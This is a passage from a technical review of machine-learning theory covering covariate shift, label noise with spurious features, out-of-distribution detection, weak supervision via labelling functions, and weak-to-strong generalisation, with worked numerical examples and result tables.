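Many pairs of shifts have no order. In one of the paper's examples, four equally common directions have training variances of 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. One shift changes these to 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24, and another changes them to 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. The ratio of the first set to the second rises and then falls as λ increases. For least squares, the second shift still gives the larger error, because its average r/λ is 4.1, compared with 2.9 for the first. For random features, the data alone don't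 determine which shift gives the larger error, because it also depends on the number of hidden units and the choice of nonlinear function.

Changes in the overall scale of the inputs also cause problems, because some nonlinear functions respond differently to large and small inputs. If a function's linear part is stronger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, the network overestimates the coefficients, and adding hidden units can make the error worse. ReLU avoids this problem because its linear part is the same at every scale. Developers also commonly standardise their inputs, which keeps the overall scale fixed.

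The best penalty for ordinary data is not always the best for shifted data. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that networks with fewer parameters than examples needed a much stronger penalty under hard shifts. In infinitely wide networks, the best penalty did not depend on the shift. This penalty can be negative, to cancel part of the built-in penalty. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, found that under covariate shift a negative penalty can be best even in linear regression with more examples than features. Their conditions depend on how the true coefficients line up with the strong and weak directions. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead draw the true coefficients at random, so every direction has the same expected importance.

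### Why wider networks lose less

For networks with more hidden units than training examples and no ridge penalty, the formula has a simple structure. The number of hidden units affects the error only through the ratio m/(h − m). In the two-level example with ReLU, φ = 0.5 and s² = 0.1, the errors are

- 0.089 + 0.249 × m/(h − m) without a shift
- 0.284 + 0.380 × m/(h − m) when test variance is equal in all directions.

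| Hidden units per training example | Error without shift | Error with shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.58 | 4.08 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The errors are very large when h is close to m. The network then has barely enough parameters to fit every noisy label, so small label errors can change the coefficients a great deal. This instability affects the shifted test more because the shift magnifies errors along weak directions. Extra hidden units remove the instability. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that, for any harder shift that leaves the average variance unchanged, the difference between shifted and unshifted error never grows as such a network becomes wider.

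Whether this is greater robustness, as they describe it, depends on the measure. In the table, the difference between the two errors shrinks, but their ratio rises from 1.6 to 3.2. Widening the network removes error that both tests share, but not the error from its failure to learn weak directions.

The two formulas also explain when the errors lie on an exact line. Since both are linear in m/(h − m), each is a linear function of the other:

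shifted error = 0.148 + 1.52 × unshifted error.

Reducing the unshifted error by 0.1 therefore reduces the shifted error by 0.152. The slope is at least 1 for a harder shift and at most 1 for an easier one, such as θ = 2, where it is 0.84. With a ridge penalty, the relationship is only approximately linear. It is strongly curved in networks with fewer hidden units than examples, because the width then affects other terms in the formula.

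This resembles the observed line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared their predictions with ImageNet results and found a slope above 1 for greyscale images, a harder test, and below 1 for images that annotators had agreed on, an easier one. But the resemblance is only partial, because their theorem is about squared error, not accuracy on a probit scale, and it varies only the width of one type of network, whereas the observed line covers many types of model.

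Miller and colleagues proposed a model that is closer to those observations. Its two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a random displacement and multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ. For a linear classifier, accuracy on the probit scale is the distance from the boundary to the centre of a cloud, divided by the spread. In high dimensions the shift multiplies this by about α/γ, because the random displacement is almost perpendicular to anything the classifier could have learned from the training data and so hardly matters. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9% and one of 84.1% falls to 75.8%. In simulations, nearest-neighbour methods and random forests followed the same line, although the theorem does not cover them. The shift in this model is not a pure covariate shift, since moving or widening the clouds generally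 also changes P(y | x).

A third explanation, by Mania and Sra, does not require Gaussian data. As *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (2022) summarises it, an approximate line appears if more accurate models correctly classify most of the examples that less accurate models do. That assumption may be closer to what real networks have in common, but it does not explain why they share this similarity. Because the three explanations derive a line from different assumptions, observing a line is weak evidence for any one of them.

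### Minimum-norm interpolation

When a linear model has more features than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit every label exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. It also fits all the label noise, but this does little harm if the noise ends up in directions that hardly affect predictions. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) distinguishes the noise a model stores in its coefficients from the noise it expresses in its predictions.

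A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose there are k strong directions and D weak ones, and each weak direction has a tiny variance v. The part of each training input in the weak directions, its weak part, has a squared length of about Dv. If D is much larger than the number of training examples m, these weak parts are almost perpendicular to one another. The model can therefore fit an error e in one label by changing its coefficients along that input's weak part, and this change has squared length e²/(Dv). A new input has variance v along the change, so the squared effect on its prediction averages only e²/D. Over all m examples, the fitted noise adds about s² × m/D to the test error, where s² is the variance of the label noise. The strong directions add about s² × k/m, as in least squares with k features.

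Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, extended this kind of result to shifted inputs. Suppose the shift multiplies the variance of every strong direction by a and that of every weak direction by b. They proved that the error due to label noise is, up to constant factors,

s² × (a × k/m + b × m/D).

When the weak directions have unequal variances, an effective number of directions replaces D. This number is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared variances.

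The table below ignores the constant factors and uses s² = 1, k = 10 and m = 100.

| Shift | 500 weak directions | 10,000 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Strong variance doubled | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Weak variance multiplied by five | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Strong variance doubled, weak variance cut to a tenth | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Extra dimensions reduce the harm from the shift in the weak directions, which raises the error by 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.04 in the larger one. They don't reduce the harm from the shift in the strong directions, which raises the error by 0.10 in both. The last row shows that the same change in the inputs can help one model and harm another. With 500 weak directions, most of the error comes from noise in those directions, so reducing their variance outweighs the doubling. With 10,000, hardly any of the error comes from that noise, so the doubling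 has the larger effect. Mallinar and colleagues call these two regimes mild and severe overparameterisation, and saw the switch between them in simulations.

The protection covers only the error from label noise. Minimum-norm interpolation leaves the coefficients along weak directions close to zero, so any signal there is lost. If the test inputs vary more in those directions, the missing signal causes a larger error, even with perfect labels. Mallinar and colleagues found this error negligible in their simulations, where the training inputs met the conditions for benign overfitting. It would matter for a rare disease visible only in fine detail that barely varied among the training films.

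They also tested the theory on photographs by fitting minimum-norm interpolators to a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and testing them on corrupted images. Accuracy rose on blurred images, because blur removes variance, and fell on images with random pixel noise, which adds variance in the weak directions. When they applied both corruptions, the result depended on the degree of overparameterisation, as the theory predicts.

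In tests on artificial data, three-layer networks resembled the minimum-norm interpolator only when the inputs had more features than there were training examples, which is unusual. When the inputs had fewer, both the supposedly helpful and the supposedly harmful shifts increased the error, regardless of the network's width. CIFAR-10 has far fewer features than training examples, however many parameters the network has, and standard image networks trained on it also did worse on both blurred and noisy images. This fits the large losses on blurred images in the previous section.

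This limits how far the theory applies to large networks. Linear regression has one parameter per feature, but a network can have more parameters without having more input features. Extra hidden units reduce the instability near h = m but do not add the weak input directions that make label noise harmless in the minimum-norm model.

Under covariate shift, regression sometimes predicts better if it uses only the directions along which the features vary most. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) proves that ridge regression, which uses all directions, can still overfit benignly if the test inputs meet certain conditions. For a wider class of shifts, its error falls only in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. The error of principal component regression, which keeps only the high-variance directions, falls in proportion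 to 1/m. With 100 times as much data, ridge regression's error would be 10 times smaller and principal component regression's would be 100 times smaller.

### Using information about the new inputs

So far, we have fitted the model without considering where it will be used. In *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how much more accurate it could be if the developer knew the covariance of both the training inputs and the new inputs. Both covariances could be estimated from large collections of unlabelled inputs.

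Their method starts with a least-squares estimate that uses the known training covariance, then applies a linear transformation to the coefficients. In the simplest case, this multiplies the coefficient along each direction by a number c between 0 and 1. Shrinking a coefficient creates bias but reduces the effect of noise. Ignoring constants, the best choice minimises

largest value of r(1 − c)² + (s²/m) × sum of rc²/λ.

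The first term is the largest bias that true coefficients of a given overall size can produce, so it contains a maximum instead of a sum.

Suppose two directions each have training variance 1, and s²/m is 1. If the test inputs also have variance 1 in both directions, the best choice is to multiply both coefficients by 1/3. If the test variance in the second direction is only 0.01, the best choice is to multiply the first coefficient by 1/2 and the second by 0. The second coefficient can no longer cause the largest bias, so keeping it would only add noise.

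For general covariance matrices, a computer can find the best linear transformation efficiently because the problem is convex. Liu and colleagues proved that no other method, linear or not, can have a substantially lower worst-case error. Importance weighting would need the ratio of the full probability densities, not just the covariances.

Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients a little after each example, uses no such information. It learns the coefficients in strong directions first and leaves those in weak directions near zero, which amounts to multiplying each coefficient by 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues proved that the method is close to optimal for some shifts if the training variances decline steadily and the true coefficients are not too large in the weak directions. Adding momentum, which carries over part of each previous adjustment, makes it close to optimal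 for more problems.

In one example, performance on shifted inputs improves suddenly as the training set grows. The training inputs have variance 1/i² along direction i, while the test inputs vary equally along the first d directions. With m examples, gradient descent can accurately learn roughly the first m^(1/3) directions. The bound on the shifted error therefore hardly changes until there are about 1,000 examples if d is 10, or 8,000 if d is 20, and then starts to fall. The error on unshifted inputs declines steadily throughout, so it can't be used to predict when the shifted error will improve.

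Developers may also have a few labelled examples from the new setting. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) proposes a method for combining them with a larger, older dataset. The method first finds the minimum-norm interpolator for the old data, then makes the smallest change to its coefficients that fits every new label exactly. The new examples determine the coefficients in the directions they cover, and the old data determines them in the remaining directions.

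This method allows the true coefficients to differ between the two settings, which is a change in P(y | x). Let q be the squared size of that difference divided by the squared size of the new coefficients, and let S be the squared size of the new coefficients divided by the noise variance of the old labels. If the features are independent and Gaussian with equal variance in both settings, M old examples reduce the average error exactly when

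S × (1 − q) > p/(p − M − 1),

where p is the number of features. Old data therefore never helps when q is 1 or more.

Too much old data can also increase the error. With p = 1,000, S = 10, q = 0.4, a noise variance of 1 and 50 new examples, the average error is 9.55 when no old examples are used. It falls to 7.56 with 591 old examples, the best number, but rises to 13.06 with 900. As M approaches p, the interpolator for the old data becomes unstable, as the random feature network does when h is close to m.

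Covariate shift can reduce the error that old data adds. If the old inputs have four times the variance of the new ones in every direction, the noise from the old data falls to a quarter and the bias does not change. Kim and colleagues call this a "free lunch". The noise falls because widely spread training inputs determine the coefficients more precisely, which is also why λ appears in the denominator of the least-squares formula. In their simulations, old data sometimes increased the error when the strong directions in the old and new data did not match, so they added a step that checks each old dataset against held-out new examples and drops any that do not help.

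### What the assumptions leave out

The exact results of Tripuraneni and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, so a covariate shift can change only the variance in each direction. Photographs are not Gaussian, and neither are X-rays, where a metal marker is either present or absent and a new kind of scanner can produce films unlike any in the training set. The theory of Mallinar and colleagues allows many other distributions, but it assumes that the training and test inputs have the same principal axes. This assumption did not hold in their experiments on photographs, but the theory's predictions were still accurate for linear models.

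Neither theory covers a network that learns its own features. The first layer in random feature regression stays random, so the network cannot learn to detect the marker or ignore it. Real networks can learn to do either, which may make them much more or much less robust than the formulas predict. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave models with learned features for future work.

Most of these results also keep P(y | x) fixed. If two hospitals define pneumonia differently, the true coefficients differ, and the decomposition by Mallinar and colleagues contains an extra term for this. The term is the sum, over all directions, of the squared difference between the coefficients times the test variance in that direction. Training on more films from the first hospital does not reduce it, and neither does correcting their labels to that hospital's definition.

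## Noisy labels and changed inputs together

In the regression theory, widening a network reduces the ordinary and the shifted error together, even with noisy labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this relationship can reverse. When networks fitted many wrong labels and the training data also contained a spurious feature, the networks with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. (Sanyal also led the earlier experiments on wrong labels and adversarial error.)

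### Coloured digits

The team coloured MNIST digits and labelled each by whether it was below 5. They flipped some of the training labels at random and made colour a spurious feature. Colour matched the label in 35% of examples in one part of the training data and 70% in another, but in only 10% of test examples. They then trained small networks, 16 to 2,048 units wide, until each fitted every training label.

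Sanyal and colleagues found that with no flipped labels, or with 15% flipped, the networks that did better on data like the training data also did better on the test digits, which had correct labels. With 20% or 25% flipped, the networks that did better on data like the training data did worse on the test digits.

Memorisation may not be the only cause. The team seem to have chosen the colours after flipping the labels. If so, the flips weakened the link between a digit's shape and its recorded label but left the link between colour and label unchanged. With 25% of labels flipped, shape agrees with the recorded label only 75% of the time, so colour becomes relatively more useful, even to a network that memorises nothing.

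### Satellite images

The second experiment does not have this problem. It used satellite images from WILDS, the collection of realistic shifts described earlier. The team kept five classes and chose training images so that 90% of them followed a fixed pairing of class and world region. Most military facilities, for example, were in Asia. They then corrupted each training label with probability 0.5. If the errors were spread evenly over the other four classes, the correct label was still four times as common as any wrong one. The test images came from later dates and lacked the artificial pairing.

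The team trained about 400 networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, with different designs, widths and training settings. They also ran three controls.

| Training condition | Relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels, all fitted | Negative |
| Clean labels, all fitted | Positive |
| Wrong labels, not all fitted | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
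| Wrong labels, no link between region and class | Almost none |

The reversal needed both wrong labels and a spurious feature. The clean-label control shows that the spurious feature could not reverse the relationship by itself, and in the last control, label noise seems to have removed the usual relationship without reversing it. The networks that did not fit every label support the idea that memorisation matters, but this group combined early stopping, stronger regularisation and narrower networks, so their effects cannot be separated.

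### How fitting wrong labels makes a shift harmful

In a linear model with one useful feature and many nuisance features, the useful feature of a mislabelled example points to the correct class. The model can therefore fit the recorded label only by giving weight to accidental details in the nuisance features.

This does little harm on new data like the training data. Suppose the model has 100 nuisance weights of size 0.1, and each nuisance feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32. Their effects mostly cancel, so together they change the model's output by only about 0.32. But if every nuisance feature moves by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the output, the output falls by 2.5, which is enough to change many predictions.

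Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with 300 features, only one of them useful, and flipped 20% of the training labels. As they added training data, the model learned the useful feature better and its in-distribution accuracy rose. But larger training sets also contain more wrong labels, about 60 in 300 examples and 120 in 600. The model gave weight to more nuisance features, and those weights grew, so its out-of-distribution accuracy fell. With clean labels, more data improved both accuracies.

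In a linear model with a fixed number of features, this stops once the examples greatly outnumber the features, because the model can no longer fit each mistake and the accidental patterns average out. A large network can memorise far more mistakes before it reaches that point.

### The nuisance-feature theorem

The theorem considers a linear model that answers "positive" when its output is above zero. The shift changes only nuisance features, so the correct label stays the same. Let k be the number of nuisance features that the model uses. The theorem has three conditions:

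- **Sensitivity:** each of the k weights has a size between τ and M.
- **Alignment:** on average, the shift moves the nuisance features in the direction that lowers the output. The average movement, giving larger weights more influence, is at least γ.
- **Small margin:** before the shift, no positive output is larger than τγk. The largest one is C.

The movement of each feature also varies independently around its average, with a spread of at most σ. For any input that the model classifies as positive, the probability that the shift changes the answer to negative is then at least

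1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

Let τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. With 100 nuisance features, the shift lowers the output by at least 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 on average. An output that began at 2 or less therefore ends at −3 or less on average. The random part of the shift has a standard deviation of at most √100 × 0.2 × 1 = 2, so zero is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. This gives Γ = 1.5²/2 = 1.125 and an error probability of at least 67.5% for an input that the model classified correctly before the shift.

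With 400 features, the average push is at least 20, while the random part has a standard deviation of at most 4. Γ rises to 10.125, and the error probability is at least 99.99%.

These figures apply only to inputs classified as positive. The same shift pushes negative outputs further below zero, so their classification does not change. If the classes are equally common and the model was accurate before the shift, overall accuracy falls towards 50%, not zero.

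The comparison also holds the weight sizes, the alignment, the spread and the largest margin fixed as k changes, but in a trained model these would probably change too. If the 400 weights were half as large, so that the sum of their squares did not change with k, and each feature moved half as far on average, the bound would return to 67.5%.

The theorem does not involve label noise. Sanyal and colleagues connected the two by proving that fitting noisy labels can give nuisance features substantial weight. Their proof covers only minimum-norm interpolation and guarantees only one large nuisance weight, while the theorem requires many. The evidence for many large nuisance weights comes from the simulation.

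### Why regression theory gives a different answer

Tripuraneni and colleagues also allow for noisy training labels, and their work differs from that of Sanyal and colleagues mainly in the kind of shift. The covariate shifts in Tripuraneni and colleagues' work change how much the inputs vary but leave the average at zero, so nuisance features push the output up as often as down. Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift in their simulation after training, moving each nuisance feature against the sign of its learned weight.

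A shift chosen without reference to the model would usually do much less damage. In the example with 100 weights of size 0.1, suppose each feature still moves by 0.25, but in a direction unrelated to the sign of its weight. The typical total effect is then 0.25 instead of 2.5.

The simulation supports this explanation. When the team varied the direction of the shift, the relationship was negative within about 45 degrees of the most harmful direction and became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. With 299 nuisance features, a random direction is typically about 87 degrees from any given one. Sanyal and colleagues argue that even slight alignment is enough for their theorem, but their simulation suggests that reversing the relationship requires much closer alignment.

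A spurious feature could provide that alignment even if nobody chose the shift to harm the model. A network that learns to associate green with low digits will make mistakes when green becomes common among high digits. This would explain why removing the link between region and class also removed the reversal in the satellite experiment.

### Lower noise rates and other spurious features

Many datasets have a far smaller share of wrong labels than these experiments used, and the team deliberately added the spurious features. The coloured digits showed no reversal when 15% of labels were wrong. Sanyal and colleagues respond that a large dataset still contains many wrong labels at a low error rate, but more data does not always make the problem worse.

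In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) compared two ways for an overparameterised linear model to fit every label. The model can use the genuine features and memorise the wrong labels, or use a spurious feature and memorise every example where that feature disagrees with the recorded label. Each memorised example requires larger weights, and training favours solutions with small weights.

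Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the spurious feature matches the correct label in 90% of them. With clean labels, a model that uses the spurious feature must memorise 100 examples, while one that uses the genuine features needs to memorise none. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the first model must memorise 300 examples and the second 250. Noise therefore halves the advantage of the genuine features, from 100 examples to 50. With 10,000 examples and the same noise, the advantage grows to 500, so extra data makes the model more likely to use the genuine features.

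In their simulation, more data reduced the error for every group of examples, despite the noise. This result is compatible with the one from Sanyal and colleagues, because whether extra data helps depends on what changes after training, and here the nuisance features had the same distribution in training and testing.

Qiao and Low also tested networks on photographs from Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, but some waterbirds appear on land and some landbirds on water. Ordinary training reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background with the original labels, but only 61.4% when 10% of the training labels were wrong. Moderate noise can do serious harm when a spurious feature is present, though Qiao and Low suspect that the problem is often milder in practice, because pretrained networks need less training and so memorise less, and because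 real spurious features are not always easier to learn than genuine ones.

In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also move in opposite directions at low noise rates, even without a deliberately added spurious feature. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet with some labels randomly changed, or on web images with some captions swapped. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer for other tasks. With 5% pretraining noise, average accuracy rose on 14 in-distribution tasks but fell on out-of-distribution ones, such as recognising sketches after training on photographs. *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024) found the same pattern with a newer network design and another set of captioned images.

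The cause may differ from that in the digit experiment, where the reversal appeared only at high noise rates. In the pretraining experiments, in-distribution accuracy also fell once noise exceeded about 5% or 10%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a little noise spreads a network's internal features over more dimensions. They suggest this helps the network distinguish familiar classes but weakens the strongest feature direction, which they link to success on unfamiliar data.

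Natural spurious features may also be more common than the usual accuracy line suggests. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that pooling different kinds of unfamiliar examples can produce a positive relationship and hide failures within the pool. This weakens the objection that the spurious features were artificial, but it provides little evidence about the noise rate. Sanyal, Qiao, Chen and their colleagues added label errors artificially in all their experiments, so the reversal has not yet been tested directly on natural errors.

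### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Studies of natural label errors have also examined how well networks recognise inputs that belong to none of the training classes. A detector scores how familiar each input seems, and users reject inputs with low scores. The simplest detector uses the network's highest class probability as the score. Others measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples.

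Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 396 classifiers. When people had mislabelled only 9% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the median AUC for detection fell by more than 5%. Uniform label noise at the same rate usually harmed detection more than human errors did. They suggest that uniform noise lowers a network's confidence on all images, whereas human errors leave it confident about the images that people label reliably. Early stopping helped almost every method.

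Many detectors failed because they confused unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the network had misclassified. The detector based on the highest class probability often separated these two groups no better than chance, however accurate the classifier was.

*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) measures how many unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The paper's method, NOODLE, corrects for label noise during training and encourages each class to form a compact group in the network's internal features. The table gives averages over six sets of unfamiliar images for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

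| Training labels | Highest class probability | Nearest training examples | NOODLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.4% | 21.1% | 14.4% |
| Human, 9% wrong | 55.0% | 24.0% | 17.8% |
| Human, 40% wrong | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.9% |
| Uniform, 10% wrong | 60.4% | 33.8% | 13.3% |
| Uniform, 30% wrong | 62.6% | 36.4% | 19.6% |
| Uniform, 50% wrong | 76.1% | 49.7% | 27.3% |

For the nearest-example detector, 40% human errors did less harm than 30% uniform noise, which agrees with the 2024 study. For NOODLE, the human errors did more harm. One possible reason is that the version used for the human CIFAR-10 labels estimates how often each class is mistaken for another. That estimate describes uniform noise well but doesn't capture how human errors depend on the image.

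Methods that restore accuracy after training on wrong labels do not necessarily restore the ability to detect unfamiliar images. In the study by Wei and colleagues, DivideMix almost eliminated the accuracy loss when people had mislabelled 40% of the training images. In Al Azad and Ibrahim's tests, it accepted 39.3% of unfamiliar images as familiar at that error rate and 65.8% when people had mislabelled 9%, more than the ordinary nearest-example detector in both cases.

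*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods for learning from noisy labels. On data with natural label errors, the most accurate method was also the best at detection for Food-101N (food photographs), but not for Animal-10N (animal photographs). On Animal-10N, the most accurate method reached 84.1% accuracy and a detection AUC of 0.830, while another had an AUC of 0.872 but only 71.7% accuracy. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, more accurate methods still tended to be better at detection, with a correlation of about 0.71.

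## Labels written by rules and by weaker models

Labeling data correctly takes time and often an expert, so many developers have a program do it. The program may be a written rule, like the one that recorded a hernia whenever an X-ray report contained the word "hernia", or a small model trained on a few correct labels. Both make mistakes that depend on the input, and a network can learn these mistakes as if they were correct patterns.

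### Data programming

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to combine many unreliable rules. People write short programs called labelling functions, which each vote for a label or abstain. One of the paper's tasks is to decide whether a sentence says that a gene causes a disease. A rule that looks up the gene and disease in a database of known links is accurate but covers few sentences. A rule that votes "yes" whenever "causes" appears between the two names covers more sentences but makes more mistakes.

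A statistical model estimates the rules' accuracy from how often they agree, without needing correct labels. The simplest version assumes that both labels are equally common and that, for a given correct label, the rules make their errors independently. If every rule also votes on every example, two rules with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A rule with accuracy a has an advantage of 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two rules' advantages.

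Suppose rules A and B agree on 74% of examples, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their advantages are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's advantage, 0.64, so A's advantage is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C. An advantage of −0.8 for A would fit equally well, so the method must assume that the rules are better than guessing. Ratner and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable and also handles abstentions.

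The model then turns each set of votes into a probability. If all three rules vote "yes", the odds of "yes" are 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If B and C vote "yes" but A votes "no", the odds are (4 × 7/3)/9, or 28 to 27, a probability of about 51%. A majority vote would record "yes" both times. In data programming, the final network trains on the probabilities, so the first example pushes it strongly towards "yes" and the second barely favours either label. The network can also use words that no rule mentions, so it can classify sentences on which every rule abstains.

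Under these and some further assumptions, Ratner and colleagues proved that the error falls with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as it would with labelled ones. In tests on text, their method scored on average 2.34 F1 points higher than the older practice of taking labels from a database of known facts. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a working system. In its user study, experts who wrote rules built models 2.8 times faster than those who labelled by hand for seven hours, and the models' performance was 45.5% higher on average.

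### When rules share their errors

Combining rules helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose three rules are each 70% accurate. If they err independently, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the three rules make the same errors, the majority vote always matches each rule and is also 70% accurate.

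Shared errors also distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose rules A, B and C are each 70% accurate, B is a copy of A, and C is independent. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C 58% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for A and B and 58% for C, so the model's labels would always match A and B, whatever C outputs.

To reduce this problem, Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two rules are similar or that one corrects the other. The model then estimates how strong the connection is. This works only for connections that the user has noticed. For example, a user may not notice that two rules for film reviews both fail on sarcasm if the rules share no words.

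Rules can also be based on different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* (2026) looks for wrong answers in benchmarks in which models turn questions into database queries. Its rules examine a query's results, its structure, and how well it matches the question. On 298 tasks with human-checked labels, the average correlation between rules of different kinds was only 0.081. This suggests that the rules share few errors, but also that they aren't very accurate, since accurate rules would usually agree with each other. If both labels were equally common, and the rules were equally accurate and made errors independently, a correlation of 0.081 would correspond to an accuracy of about 64%. Removing one kind of evidence lowered the system's F1 score by up to 4.4 points.

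Language models can now write the rules. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) compared rules written by code-generating models with human-written ones on WRENCH, a standard benchmark for weak supervision, and reported promising results for the model-written rules. Language models can also label examples directly. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025), GPT-4o was often accurate but did poorly on ChemProt, a dataset of specialist sentences about chemicals and proteins. The paper judged that GPT-4o needed too much computation to be practical, and noted that people can read a rule to see why an example received its label.

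### What a few clean labels are worth

After data programming, researchers developed more elaborate methods for training networks on weak labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that the success of these methods depended heavily on clean validation examples, which developers used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues asked whether training on those examples would be better.

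*Weaker Than You Think* used eight language datasets from WRENCH:

- AGNews, for news topics
- IMDb and Yelp, for positive and negative reviews
- TREC, for types of question
- SemEval and ChemProt, for relations between things named in a sentence
- CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes, for finding names in text.

Their training sets ranged from about 1,700 to 116,000 texts. Simply training on the clean validation examples was much more useful than keeping them for validation.

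The team then repeated the comparison with between 5 and 50 clean examples per class. The simplest way to use both kinds of label was to train a network on the weak labels in the ordinary way and then continue training on the clean ones. Training on the clean examples removed most of the elaborate methods' advantage, even with only five examples per class, which is 20 labelled articles for the four classes of AGNews.

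This means that elaborate corrections for errors in weak labels add little once a few clean labels are available. The weak labels themselves are still useful, because the simple method starts with them. Five clean examples per class can also be hard to find if a class is rare. If it makes up one text in 1,000, an annotator who reads texts at random will need to read about 5,000 to find five.

In a later thesis, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, Zhu (2025) compared the effects of weak labels and of label errors that do not depend on the input. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reached good accuracy before it began to memorise the input-independent errors, and early stopping with a noisy validation set worked about as well as more complex methods. But pretrained models fitted wrong weak labels quickly, often faster than correct ones.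 With weak labels, a noisy validation set was unreliable, probably because it contained the same mistakes. Zhu concluded that early stopping with weak labels needs at least a small clean validation set.

Even carefully made labels contain some errors. Zhu cites several studies that found about 5% of the labels in CoNLL-03 to be wrong, in both the training and the test data.

The thesis also found that large language models learned to translate better from 32 high-quality pairs of sentences than from 1,024 medium-quality pairs. The poorer translations were still useful. Zhu paired them with better translations of the same sentences and trained the model to prefer the better ones, which significantly improved its translations.

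### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A weaker model can supply the labels instead of rules. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-2 on correct labels for a task, used it to label new examples, and then trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes how GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 in some settings, although it had been given only GPT-2's imperfect labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and they call the weak model the teacher and the strong one the student. They use it to study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

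The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or 50%. A student that scores 55% after training on the weak labels is less accurate than its teacher, and the result is −5/20, or −25%.

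### Teachers that label unfamiliar data

The original experiments assumed that the teacher's training data, the examples it labelled and the test examples all came from the same distribution. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested what happens when the teacher labels unfamiliar data. Their teacher was AlexNet, an early image network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It labelled images from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 types of corruption, such as blur, random noise and frost, to ImageNet photographs. The student, a newer network pretrained without labels, learned from AlexNet's labels for one type of corruption and was tested on other images with the same corruption.

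Averaged over two versions of the experiment, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corruption types. The count was 6 when the team used AlexNet unchanged and 14 when they retrained its final layer. The table gives some results from the first version.

| Images | Teacher | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74% |
| Changed brightness | 42.7% | 58.6% | 40% |
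| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Fog | 13.9% | 47.3% | 2% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 40.1% | −1% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9% |

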